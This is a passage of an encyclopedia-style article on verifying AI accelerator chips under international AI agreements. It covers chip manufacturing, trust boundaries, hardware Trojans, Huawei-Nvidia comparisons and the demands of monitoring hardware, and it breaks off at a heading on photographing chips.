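# Verifying or jointly producing leading-edge AI chips

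## How advanced chips are made and what verification must show

Verifying or jointly producing leading-edge AI chips is an open problem in designing international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposed agreements would restrict how states develop or use powerful AI systems, and each party would want evidence that its rivals comply. Large AI systems need a great deal of computing hardware, so the hardware is a natural place to look for that evidence. But a chip's records are only as credible as its maker, so a state that suspects a rival of cheating will also suspect the rival's chips. There is no accepted method for confirming that an advanced chip from another country contains nothing hidden, and no rival states have built such a chip together.

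### From specification to packaged chip

An accelerator, a chip specialised for training or running AI models, begins as a written specification. Architects at the design company (Nvidia, for the vast majority of AI chips) set down what the chip should do and how well. *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors* points out that such a specification can run to thousands of pages and still leave open what the chip should *not* do. That report, by the Computing Community Consortium and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, two American research bodies, came out of a January 2013 workshop. Engineers turn the specification into code that describes how data moves through the chip from one clock tick to the next. Software tools then translate the code into logic gates, place each gate on the silicon and route the wires between them. Most companies design only part of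 the chip themselves and buy ready-made blocks from other firms for the rest. The end product is the layout file, a geometric description of every layer of the chip.

Most design companies own no factory, so they send the design file to a foundry, a company that runs chip factories (fabs) for other firms' designs. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. The website If Anyone Builds It, which carries a draft treaty on AI with explanatory notes, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips in AI hardware at around 90 percent. A mask maker, often a separate specialist, produces a patterned plate, the mask, for each layer in the file. In the fab, a lithography machine uses light and the mask to print the pattern on a coated silicon wafer, other machines etch the pattern and add or remove material, and the cycle repeats with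 the next mask. The fab builds the transistors first, then adds a dozen or more layers of metal wiring on top, with insulator in between. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

The wafer is then cut into individual chips. A packaging plant mounts each chip, placing it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from one of two or three suppliers if it is an accelerator, and test engineers remove the faulty parts. In 2013 CCC and SRC estimated that the whole process takes 12 to 24 months and involves hundreds of engineers at companies around the world. They also noted that fabs sometimes alter the layout they receive so that it will print reliably, generally in consultation with the designer but possibly without the designer's knowledge. This matters for verification because even an honestly made chip may differ slightly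 from the file its designer approved.

### What a node name means

Foundries sell their manufacturing processes in generations called nodes, labelled "5 nm", "3 nm" and so on. These labels no longer track the size of a circuit's features. If every feature shrank from 3 to 2 nanometres, the same area would hold (3/2)² = 2.25 times as many transistors. TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, fits only about 15 percent more than its predecessor N3E on designs that mix logic, memory and analog circuits, according to TSMC figures in a forum post on SemiWiki. The name of TSMC's later A14 process suggests 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. Shrinking every feature from 2 to 1.4 nanometres would double the density, but TSMC promises a gain of about 20 percent.

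Manufacturers also split and merge generations in their labels for marketing reasons. Heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* notes that TSMC counts its "4 nm" variants in the 5 nm generation, whose products include Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* describes A16, despite its new name, as essentially the improved 2 nm process N2P with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer. A treaty limit set at "3 nm" would therefore depend on how manufacturers choose to name their processes.

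The leading-edge node is the most advanced process in volume production at a given time, which in late 2026 is the 2 nm generation. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported that TSMC began mass production of 2 nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2025 and planned to ramp up five 2 nm fabs during 2026. Intel's competing process, 18A, is already used in its Panther Lake processors, according to Wccftech's *TSMC A16 node promises speed boost, power cut over 2nm*. At the end of November, IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reported that TSMC expected large-scale production on its A16 process around the turn of the year and the first chips about a year later, with Nvidia reportedly the first customer. TSMC's A14 process should enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to Chen's *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*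 (2026).

A new process node takes time to bring in much revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, the 2 nm generation brought in 3 percent of wafer revenue at TSMC (2026), against 30 percent for 3 nm and 33 percent for 5 nm. Many accelerators in service therefore come from a process one or two generations behind the newest. These chips are little easier to verify, because they too have billions of transistors under many layers of wiring. Designers also keep moving to newer nodes for speed and energy savings, so verifiers will have to keep adapting to new processes.

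### Who has to trust what

In arms control, the prover is the party that must show it is keeping an agreement, and the verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims. States often take both roles at once, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025). Their report, from a group centred on Oxford, is the fullest statement of the problem. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in June 2026, assumes worse of both parties. It assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected. It also assumes that the verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal the prover's AI models and data, so each side has reason to fear the other's hardware.

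A unilaterally trusted chip is one that a single party trusts, usually because it made the chip itself. A mutually trusted chip is one that both parties accept does only what they agreed. The obstacle to mutual trust is the possibility of a hidden modification, or hardware Trojan, which is a deliberate, undisclosed departure from the agreed design. It might leak data, disable the chip or let an outsider control it. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) conclude that a Trojan can be inserted during chip design, during the integration of purchased design blocks, or during manufacture.

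They also rate, on a ten-point scale, the danger of people at different stages working together. A conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer 6, since the designer knows best where a change would go unnoticed. The scores show only the order of severity. A commercial customer can hope that somebody in the chain is honest, but a verifier facing the sort of prover that Cankaya describes cannot, because every firm may answer to one government or its allies. All three could then conspire, which is the case that scores 10.

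How much damage a modified chip can do depends on whether it is inside the trust boundary, the line around the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its guarantees to hold. If an agreement relies on an accelerator to keep a truthful log of its own work, the accelerator is inside the boundary, and a hidden modification in it could falsify the log. If the verifier instead checks recordings made by a network tap, a separate device on the network cable that records everything passing in and out, the boundary can include the tap and the checking equipment but exclude the accelerator, as long as the accelerator has no other way to communicate.

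### Counting, matching and ruling out

A verifier might want to check how many chips a state has made, whether a chip matches an agreed design, or whether it does anything beyond that design. Treaty proposals tend to focus on the first two. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both as purposes of fab inspection. Inspectors could confirm that a plant stays within a chip production limit, or that it makes only authorised designs.

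Counting looks the most tractable, because an inspector can count wafers without knowing what the transistors on them do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits at the fab, and documents that track components through the supply chain. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, probably only two or three plants support the 5 nm process used for most AI chips, and inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by the AI chips' large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits.

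The count would still miss any fab or data centre that nobody declared. In the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader of Cankaya's draft argued that both sides need a way of tracking chips that they trust, whatever is done about the chips themselves. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important, but left it out of scope. Harack and colleagues observe that the money and skilled people a country puts into known chip production are not available for secret production, so a verifier can roughly estimate how much the count could be missing.

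Matching a chip means comparing it with a reference, such as the layout file. A loose match is easy to check because it requires only that the part in the rack be the listed model, with the right memory and connectors. A strict match requires every shape on every layer to be where the layout file puts it, allowing for changes the fab made so that the design could be printed. Ruling out hidden modifications requires a strict match.

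Verification must also show that the chip does nothing else. In 2013, CCC and SRC wrote that the industry spends heavily on checking that a chip does what it was designed to do, but far less on checking whether it does anything else. Its routine tests are not meant to find secretly added circuits.

Even for a chip whose only job is to add two 64-bit numbers, showing that it never does anything else is much harder than showing that it can add. To show that it can add, the prover feeds it some pairs of numbers and the verifier checks the sums. To show by testing that it *never* does anything but add, they would have to try all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion tests a second, this would take some ten billion billion years. A saboteur needs the chip to misbehave on only one pair, and the verifier learns almost nothing about that pair by testing a billion others. Testing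 is harder still for a chip with memory, which this adder lacks, because the trigger could be a sequence of inputs of any length. A modification could also leak information through the chip's heat or power draw without ever producing a wrong answer.

This is a case of what Harack and colleagues call an asymmetric burden of proof. One good demonstration can show that something exists, but showing that it does not exist may require an exhaustive search of the places where it could be. They note that the established way to prove you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Arms-control inspectors deal with the asymmetry by starting from declared objects, looking separately for undeclared ones, and accounting for inputs whose total quantity is known. These methods suit fabs and stocks of chips, but they work less well for the inside of a chip, where a hidden modification may use up almost nothing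 that a verifier could audit.

Engineers can also prove mathematically that the design of an adder gives the right sum for every input, and the industry does this for components such as floating-point addition. For the proof to apply to a physical chip, the verifier must also know that the chip matches the design exactly, with nothing added or altered. Ruling out hidden behaviour therefore requires both a clean design and an exact match, and even then the proof covers only the kinds of behaviour that engineers thought to model. This may be feasible for a small, open design on an older node, which has larger features. For electronics in general, however, Cankaya quotes a review from nuclear arms control, a field that has worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

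### The problem as Harack and colleagues state it

Harack and colleagues find obstacles to both ways of verifying a leading-edge chip, which are watching it being made and examining it afterwards. Watching production could expose trade secrets to which the leading foundries and designers partly owe their position, and their home governments would regard that exposure as an economic and even a military risk. For finished chips above a certain level of miniaturisation and complexity, Harack and colleagues see no feasible method of verification. No known technique can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, so an inspected chip cannot be used. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so finding no problems in a sample does not show that the rest of the batch is sound.

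The report concludes that a verification scheme that depends on semiconductors must either solve the problem of cooperative production or find a way to keep leading-edge chips outside its trust boundary. One obstacle to cooperation is the makers' interest in secrecy. The report says a protocol that protected their secrets could change that calculation, and would allow verification mechanisms inside the fastest hardware. The other obstacle is the technical limit on inspection. The report claims only that no adequate method is known, and it calls for research on where the practical limit lies.

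The competing responses try to get around different parts of this statement. One is to inspect chips more thoroughly, by taking samples apart layer by layer and comparing them with the agreed design. Another is to leave production with its present makers and monitor it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2026) think this would take several overlapping safeguards, because no single technique protects enough. Rival states could also design and make the chip together, so that each side's engineers see what goes into it. A different approach treats the accelerator as untrusted and surrounds it with simpler hardware that both sides can check. The flexHEG proposal ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), for example, puts a secure processor next to the AI chip. Cankaya would do without mutually trusted chips. Each side would re-run a random sample of the prover's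 recorded computations on hardware that it alone trusts, and the two would compare results. The only parts both sides would need to trust are simple analog ones, such as splitters for optical fibre.

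## Why AI accelerators need the newest processes and much monitoring hardware does not

Several of these responses assume that the hardware checking an accelerator can be far simpler than the accelerator itself. If so, engineers could build the checking hardware on an older node, where inspection is easier and more countries have fabs. How far this holds depends on what a chip loses on an older process and how much computing each checking task takes.

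### Why smaller transistors use less energy

A digital chip uses energy mainly by charging and discharging the capacitances of its transistors and wires. The textbook formula for this dynamic power is P = αCV²f, where α is the share of the circuit that switches in an average clock cycle, C is the capacitance that the circuit charges, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. Because V is squared, lowering it saves more power than lowering any other term by the same proportion.

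Until the mid-2000s, engineers could shrink a transistor and lower its voltage together, following a rule called Dennard scaling. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) gives the factors for one generation. A transistor's length and width fall to 0.7 of their old values, so its area falls to 0.7², or about half. Voltage and capacitance also each fall to 0.7, so the energy of one switch, which is proportional to CV², falls to 0.7³, or about a third. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so the clock could run about 1.4 times as fast. A new chip of the same size therefore held twice as many transistors and ran them at this higher speed without drawing more power than the old one.

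Dennard scaling ended when voltages stopped falling. A transistor's supply voltage has to stay comfortably above the threshold at which it turns on, and lowering that threshold makes the transistor leak more current when it is off. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) attributes the end of Dennard scaling to the growing static power from this leakage, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) dates the break to about 2004.

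If features shrink to 0.7 times their previous dimensions but the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 times its previous value. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so at the same clock speed they use 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the power, and the cooling system must remove 40 percent more heat from each square millimetre. Features also shrink less per generation than they used to, as TSMC's modest recent gains in density show.

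Efficiency has still kept improving. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that the arithmetic per watt of graphics processors, which include Nvidia's accelerators, doubled every three to four years. Some of that gain came from better design. *FFT, FMM, and Multigrid on the Road to Exascale* (2018) projected that efficiency gains per transistor would be slower than in the past, and that the rest of the improvement would come from chip architecture.

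For verification, the relevant comparison is from the newest process back to an older one. If the older process has features ten times as large, each transistor needs about 100 times the area. Switching it takes about ten times the energy at the same voltage, and 1,000 times if the voltage is also ten times higher, as under the classical scaling rule. The real figure is somewhere in between. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) likewise warned in *Verifiable ASICs* that chips from a trusted maker could be orders of magnitude slower or costlier than those from an advanced fab that the buyer does not trust.

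### The processes behind the accelerators of 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, lists the processes of several accelerators in its 2026 report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Together with Nvidia's Blackwell, they are:

| Accelerator | Process |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | TSMC 4 nm, part of the 5 nm generation |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3P, part of the 3 nm generation |
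| AMD MI450X | a TSMC N2 die stacked on an N3P die |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3, in the 5–7 nm class |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm class |

US export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest foundry, from buying extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints its finest layers in several passes with older equipment. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P fits 224 million.

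A verifier could not have learned who made the Ascend 910C's dies from the name on the package. It took a teardown to establish that. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910C and its predecessor, and that every one contained dies from TSMC. Lockwood's public reference page on the Ascend line attributes the 910C's compute dies to SMIC. Huawei had got around sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company.

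### What an older process costs

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is the best available measure of the penalty for using older processes. Export controls prevent Huawei from using TSMC's newer processes. Epoch AI counts Huawei among the world's most capable engineering organisations, so weak design is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The table compares Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip with the faster memory. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second.

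| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | B300 relative to 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1 PFLOPS | about 5 PFLOPS | about 5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 |
| Link to other chips, one way | 1.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 |
| Area of the compute dies | about 800 mm² | up to about 1,700 mm² | about 2 |

The process accounts for only part of the B300's lead in arithmetic. Rubin's process is twice as dense as SMIC's, but the B300 uses an older TSMC process than Rubin, so its density advantage is less than twofold. Its larger area contributes another factor of about two. The rest comes from factors such as clock speed, power budget and the design of the arithmetic units. The two arithmetic rows show how much design matters, since the same two chips differ by a factor of 5 in one number format and 6.75 in another.

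The best version of Huawei's newer 950DT chip delivers 0.55 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, according to Lockwood, while the older Ascend 910C delivers about 0.78 (300 PFLOPS across a 384-chip system). The 950DT has two dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C, and the lost area outweighed any gain from the newer process.

But that choice was probably a side effect of the process. Defects land at random on a wafer, so the share of dies without one falls exponentially as the dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip work, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. For a 400 mm² die, the same formula gives 35 percent. A foundry struggling with an immature process therefore pushes its customers towards smaller dies, and their chips end up with less area as well as lower transistor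 density.

Memory bandwidth depends mostly on the high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make on other production lines. The B300 has only twice the 950DT's bandwidth. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 about $40,000, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters for running a model because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again to produce each new word.

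The power penalty is harder to estimate. Huawei rates a server with eight 950DT chips at 6.43 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic and a maximum input of 14.5 kW, or 0.44 PFLOPS per kilowatt. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws 145 kW and delivers about 356 PFLOPS, or 2.5 per kilowatt. By these figures Nvidia's rack is 5.5 times as efficient, but this overstates the gap because the Huawei server's maximum rating also covers its fans and ordinary processors at full load. TrendForce gives 600 watts for a single card with the same compute die. The Nvidia rack is only 1.8 times as efficient as that card, but this understates the gap because the card's figure excludes the rest of the server.

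Whole systems of the previous generation fall inside that range. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix 384 uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Tom's Hardware puts the ratio at 2.3, using slightly different power figures (559 kW against 145 kW).

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, allows a check at full scale. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its chips from Huawei's sales over time. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B chips were running there in November 2026, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the computing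 equipment at 170 MW. Horinger therefore delivers about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Blackwell rack delivers about 1,240, or 2.6 times as many.

These figures are theoretical, and real performance may be lower. Cottier and Bye count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured it at 0.6 when running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. At that rate, Horinger would equal about 64,000 H100s.

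### Can more chips and more electricity make up the difference?

A state with cheap electricity might accept chips made on an older process, even if they are a few times less efficient. Huawei has made this its strategy. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to the company's customers, Xu (2025) conceded that mainland China will lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time" and proposed linking very large numbers of chips instead.

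The strategy works for a single machine. The CloudMatrix 384 has about five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, each about a third as powerful, which gives it almost twice the computing power. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues argue that its high electricity use is not a major obstacle in China, which has added as much generating capacity in roughly a decade as the entire US grid has.

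Running a chip more slowly can recover some of the lost efficiency, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage, and power falls with the square of the voltage. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* puts the possible saving at up to a hundredfold for circuits that run close to the threshold voltage. The owner then needs still more chips, and so more silicon, to do the same work.

Huawei, however, does not have enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, worth 23 million. Nvidia's total is about 26 times larger because it would make about four times as many chips, each with 6.6 times the computing power. To match that total with chips of its present performance, Huawei would have to raise production 26-fold, to about 39 million accelerators a year. At the 1.5 kW per chip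 that Horinger uses, a year's output would draw about 59 gigawatts, which China might conceivably be able to supply.

Memory is the tightest limit on production in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold as Chinese memory makers expand, and Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to ninefold. Chip performance, which depends partly on the manufacturing process, would then matter almost as much as memory supply.

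The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's numbers do not support that. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to everything Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The claim roughly fits these numbers only if one counts only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, leaving out those that use stockpiled or smuggled memory or the cheaper memory in some of Huawei's chips.

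Better packaging can partly substitute for a newer process. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970. It has brought the 960 forward, with one version due in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 to use a new one that increases density by only 20 percent. Most of the fourfold improvement must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. From 2030 Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic in its Ascend chips, and by 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process using 5 nm-class transistors. The stacked chips would still be less power-efficient than single-layer 1.4 nm chips, with lower yields and higher costs.

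Nvidia can use all of these methods too, on top of a better process. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Using large numbers of chips also makes them harder to connect. Huawei's next system links up to 8,192 accelerators but cannot connect every pair at full speed, so messages between distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei's software is another handicap, unrelated to the process node. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

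The need for the newest processes is economic and competitive. A large AI model can run on older chips, but less efficiently. An international agreement could in principle put everyone at the same disadvantage by allowing only accelerators made with a process old enough to inspect. But this would make cheating more rewarding. If each permitted chip did a fifth of the work of a leading-edge one, a hidden stock of leading-edge chips could match the computing power of a declared stock five times as large.

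### Sorting the monitoring tasks by what they demand

Monitoring hardware escapes this competition when its job has a fixed size. A seal has only to show whether somebody opened a cabinet, and a faster seal is no better. The tasks that verification proposals mention most differ enormously in how much data they handle:

| Task | Rough demand | Is an older node enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | little or no computing | yes |
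| Cameras and analogue sensors | megabits per second for compressed video, less for a power meter | yes |
| Signing records | one short calculation per record | yes |
| Hashing data | in proportion to the data | yes, with many circuits in parallel |
| Recording traffic that leaves a data centre | around 400 gigabits per second for 100,000 chips running a language model | yes, if the links are slow enough |
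| Recording traffic between accelerators | thousands of gigabits per second for every chip | doubtful |
| Re-execution | the same arithmetic as the original computation | no, except at a large cost in chips |

To sign a log, a device first reduces it to a hash, a fingerprint of typically 32 bytes, and then signs only the hash. Signing therefore takes the same small amount of computation however large the log is, and the chip in a bank card can do it.

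The hash has to cover every byte. SHA-256, a standard hash function, puts 64 bytes at a time through 64 rounds of mixing, so a simple circuit that does one round per clock tick processes one byte per tick. At 250 million ticks per second, a modest speed even for an old process, it handles a quarter of a gigabyte per second. Each circuit needs roughly 20,000 logic gates, so a designer can increase the speed by putting hundreds of circuits side by side, each working on its own part of the data.

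Re-execution is the exception, because it repeats the accelerator's own work. A verifier who re-runs one in every thousand computations from a site of 100,000 accelerators needs about 100 comparable chips, or 500 chips that are a fifth as fast. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, which makes it harder to tell honest results from dishonest ones.

Where a monitoring task runs can matter more than how much computing it needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a layer of verification in which accelerators log their own activity. Logging may take little computing, and it would show more of what the chips do than any other method. But the logging circuit is part of the accelerator, so the same possibly untrusted supplier makes it on the same advanced process. The existing chips might also prove too insecure and need replacing.

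Engineers can sometimes move such a circuit out of the accelerator. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) tested a design in which several small chips sit on a shared silicon base, the interposer, and exchange all their data through monitors in that base. The researchers laid out 64 simple processor cores in a 65 nm process, to represent an advanced but untrusted fab, and the base in a 90 nm process, to represent an older, trusted one. They left out memory protection because their 90 nm design library had no memory blocks. The two processes are also close in capability, so the test gives little evidence about whether a 90 nm base could keep up with a 3 nm accelerator and its several terabytes per second of memory traffic. The same uncertainty about speed applies to FlexHEG, the secure processor beside the AI chip.

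### How little leaves a data centre

Traffic at the edge of a data centre is a much smaller problem. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya estimates it for a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), all running language models at full capacity. Each chip produces about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so the site produces about 200 million. Cankaya assumes that the site wastefully sends every token in its own packet of formatted text, and arrives at 400 gigabits per second. That is 50 gigabytes a second, or 250 bytes per token. The token itself needs only about four bytes, so the real traffic could be much lower.

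Newer chips use up some of it. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a rack of Nvidia's current chips produced between 1,920 and 9,228 tokens per second per chip, depending on the software. At the top rate and the same 250 bytes per token, 100,000 chips would generate about 1,850 gigabits of traffic per second, 4.6 times Cankaya's figure.

A single accelerator's internal link is faster than either. A Blackwell chip can send 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) per second to its neighbours, which is 18 times Cankaya's figure for the whole site. A Rubin chip can send twice as much as a Blackwell chip. The chips inside a cluster constantly exchange the intermediate results of a computation, while only the finished text is sent outside.

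Cankaya's calculation covers only text. Video would need far more bandwidth, as would training a single model across several sites. Even at a low bandwidth of 50 gigabytes a second, someone could send a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, out of the building in 20 seconds, so a tap has to capture all the traffic.

Cankaya notes that commercial network cards and reprogrammable chips costing a couple of thousand dollars already process more than 800 gigabits per second. Cost is therefore not an obstacle, but an affordable modern chip is no easier to trust than an expensive one. A better argument for older nodes is that the work can be split across many slower circuits. Engineers standardised 10-gigabit Ethernet in 2002, when the newest chips had 130 nm features, and forty such links would carry Cankaya's 400 gigabits per second. Hashing the stream would take 200 of the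 simple circuits described above, or about 16 million transistors, compared with tens of billions in an accelerator.

### Fast links inside the cluster

Moving data seems to depend less on an advanced process than computing with it does, and Huawei's chips offer some evidence for this. The Ascend 950 is about five times slower than the B300 at 8-bit arithmetic, yet it can send slightly more data per second to neighbouring chips. It has 72 lanes of 112 gigabits per second each, which together carry about 1,000 gigabytes a second in each direction. Lockwood lists two dies for input and output, separate from the two that do the arithmetic, and Nvidia does something similar with Rubin. A designer could make such dies on an older process than the rest of the chip.

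But "older" here still means a process of roughly 5–7 nm, and a much older one would require slower lanes. With lanes of 10 gigabits per second, the Ascend 950 would need about 800 of them instead of 72. A die has little room for that many because its connections leave at the edges. Doubling a die's width and length quadruples its computing power but only doubles its edge, so designers have to push more data through every millimetre of edge.

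A recorder for these links would need the same fast lanes, and getting the data into it would be harder than hashing the data. Hashing fast enough to keep up with one Blackwell chip would take 3,600 of the simple circuits, or about 290 million transistors. That is roughly as many as Intel put into its Core 2 Duo desktop processor in 2006 on a 65 nm process.

On a slow optical link, the receiver only has to tell light from dark. Fast links commonly use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits and a 112-gigabit lane carries 56 billion pulses a second. At that rate the pulses smear into one another. A digital signal processor corrects this by multiplying each sample and its neighbours by a set of coefficients and adding up the results. With twenty coefficients, one lane requires more than a trillion multiplications a second. Makers use advanced nodes so that the processor can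 do this without overheating a module about the size of a finger. Marvell, an American chip company, announced a 3 nm signal processor for 1.6-terabit optical modules in December 2024.

Some optical modules, including the 6,912 simpler, linear modules in the CloudMatrix 384, lack this processor. Circuits in the chips at either end of the fibre do its job instead, so a tap on the fibre would need such circuits too. The links are also getting faster. According to Lockwood, a later Huawei system, built on the Ascend 960, will replace 48,000 conventional modules with 5,500 optical engines. The engines sit close to the chips and carry 7.2 terabits per second each.

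At the edge of a data centre, an agreement could avoid the need for fast receivers by requiring all outside traffic to pass through a bank of slow links. The prover's own equipment could convert between fast and slow before the data reached the tap, and nobody else would need to trust that equipment. Inside the cluster, slow links would severely slow the computation. A verifier could record only a sample of the internal links, but each recorder would still need a fast receiver. Cankaya estimates that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even for a single state that wants them only for its own use.

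## Inspecting finished chips

A state can obtain and examine a rival's chips even if it has no say in how they are made. Nobody has to let inspectors into a fab, redesign a product or spend years building a trusted supply chain. A hidden modification consists of transistors, wires or altered material somewhere on the die, so a thorough enough examination should find it. Firms such as TechInsights already take chips apart commercially. If the examiners choose their samples at random, a maker risks exposure with every altered chip it ships. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a post from a research group in the blockchain industry, mentions the view that the risk of exposure alone would deter most makers, though Flashbots does not want to rely on it.

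Even a crude look inside a package can be informative. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a set of microSD cards all labelled with the same brand and capacity. When Huang, a hardware engineer, dissolved their plastic in acid, he found very different chips inside and suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs.

To find a small modification, the examiner needs something trustworthy to compare the chip with. Comparing many chips with one another reveals any that differ, but it fails if every chip has the same modification. The alternative is to compare the chip with its layout file, but foundries guard both that file and the process details needed to interpret it. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process whose details a foundry had made public was 130 nm. A foundry could instead show the file to a few examiners, who would announce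 only whether the chip matched. But outsiders would have limited trust in examiners the foundry had picked, and if a rival state sent its own examiners, it would learn the maker's secrets.

### Electrical tests and side effects

In an electrical test, a machine sends signals to the chip's pins and checks whether the outputs match what the design should produce. The pins connect directly to only a small part of a modern chip, so designers add scan chains, which link the chip's internal memory elements into long strings. The tester shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into a string, runs the chip for one clock tick, and shifts the result out to see whether the logic between the memory elements worked. Makers test every chip this way before sale, usually within minutes. The tests don't destroy the chip, but they don't produce an image of it either.

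As with the 64-bit adder, a modification triggered by one rare input will almost certainly pass testing, and it can be tiny. Flashbots estimates that a circuit to detect one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 logic gates, or more than 400 transistors, in a chip that has tens of billions. Huang points out that a dishonest maker could also add circuits that give the tester the expected answers. Designers can build in circuits to detect tampering, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that a malicious manufacturer could alter those as well.

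Examiners can also look for the side effects of extra circuits, which draw current and slow down the signals they are connected to. They run the same program on many chips, precisely measure each one's power draw or signal delays, and look for chips that differ from the rest or from a trusted reference. This also leaves the chip unharmed. Flashbots thinks this method would probably catch modifications that are always active, such as a circuit that constantly leaks data.

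A dormant circuit is much harder to notice because chips naturally differ slightly from one another, and a small addition is hard to distinguish from that variation. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* reports that the method typically finds only modifications that are at most three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. In a chip with 50 billion transistors, the smallest detectable modification would have about 5 million transistors, which is 12,500 times the size of the 400-transistor trigger. The limit is more than a decade old and instruments have improved since, but they would have had to improve enormously to close the gap.

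### Photographing the chip through its back

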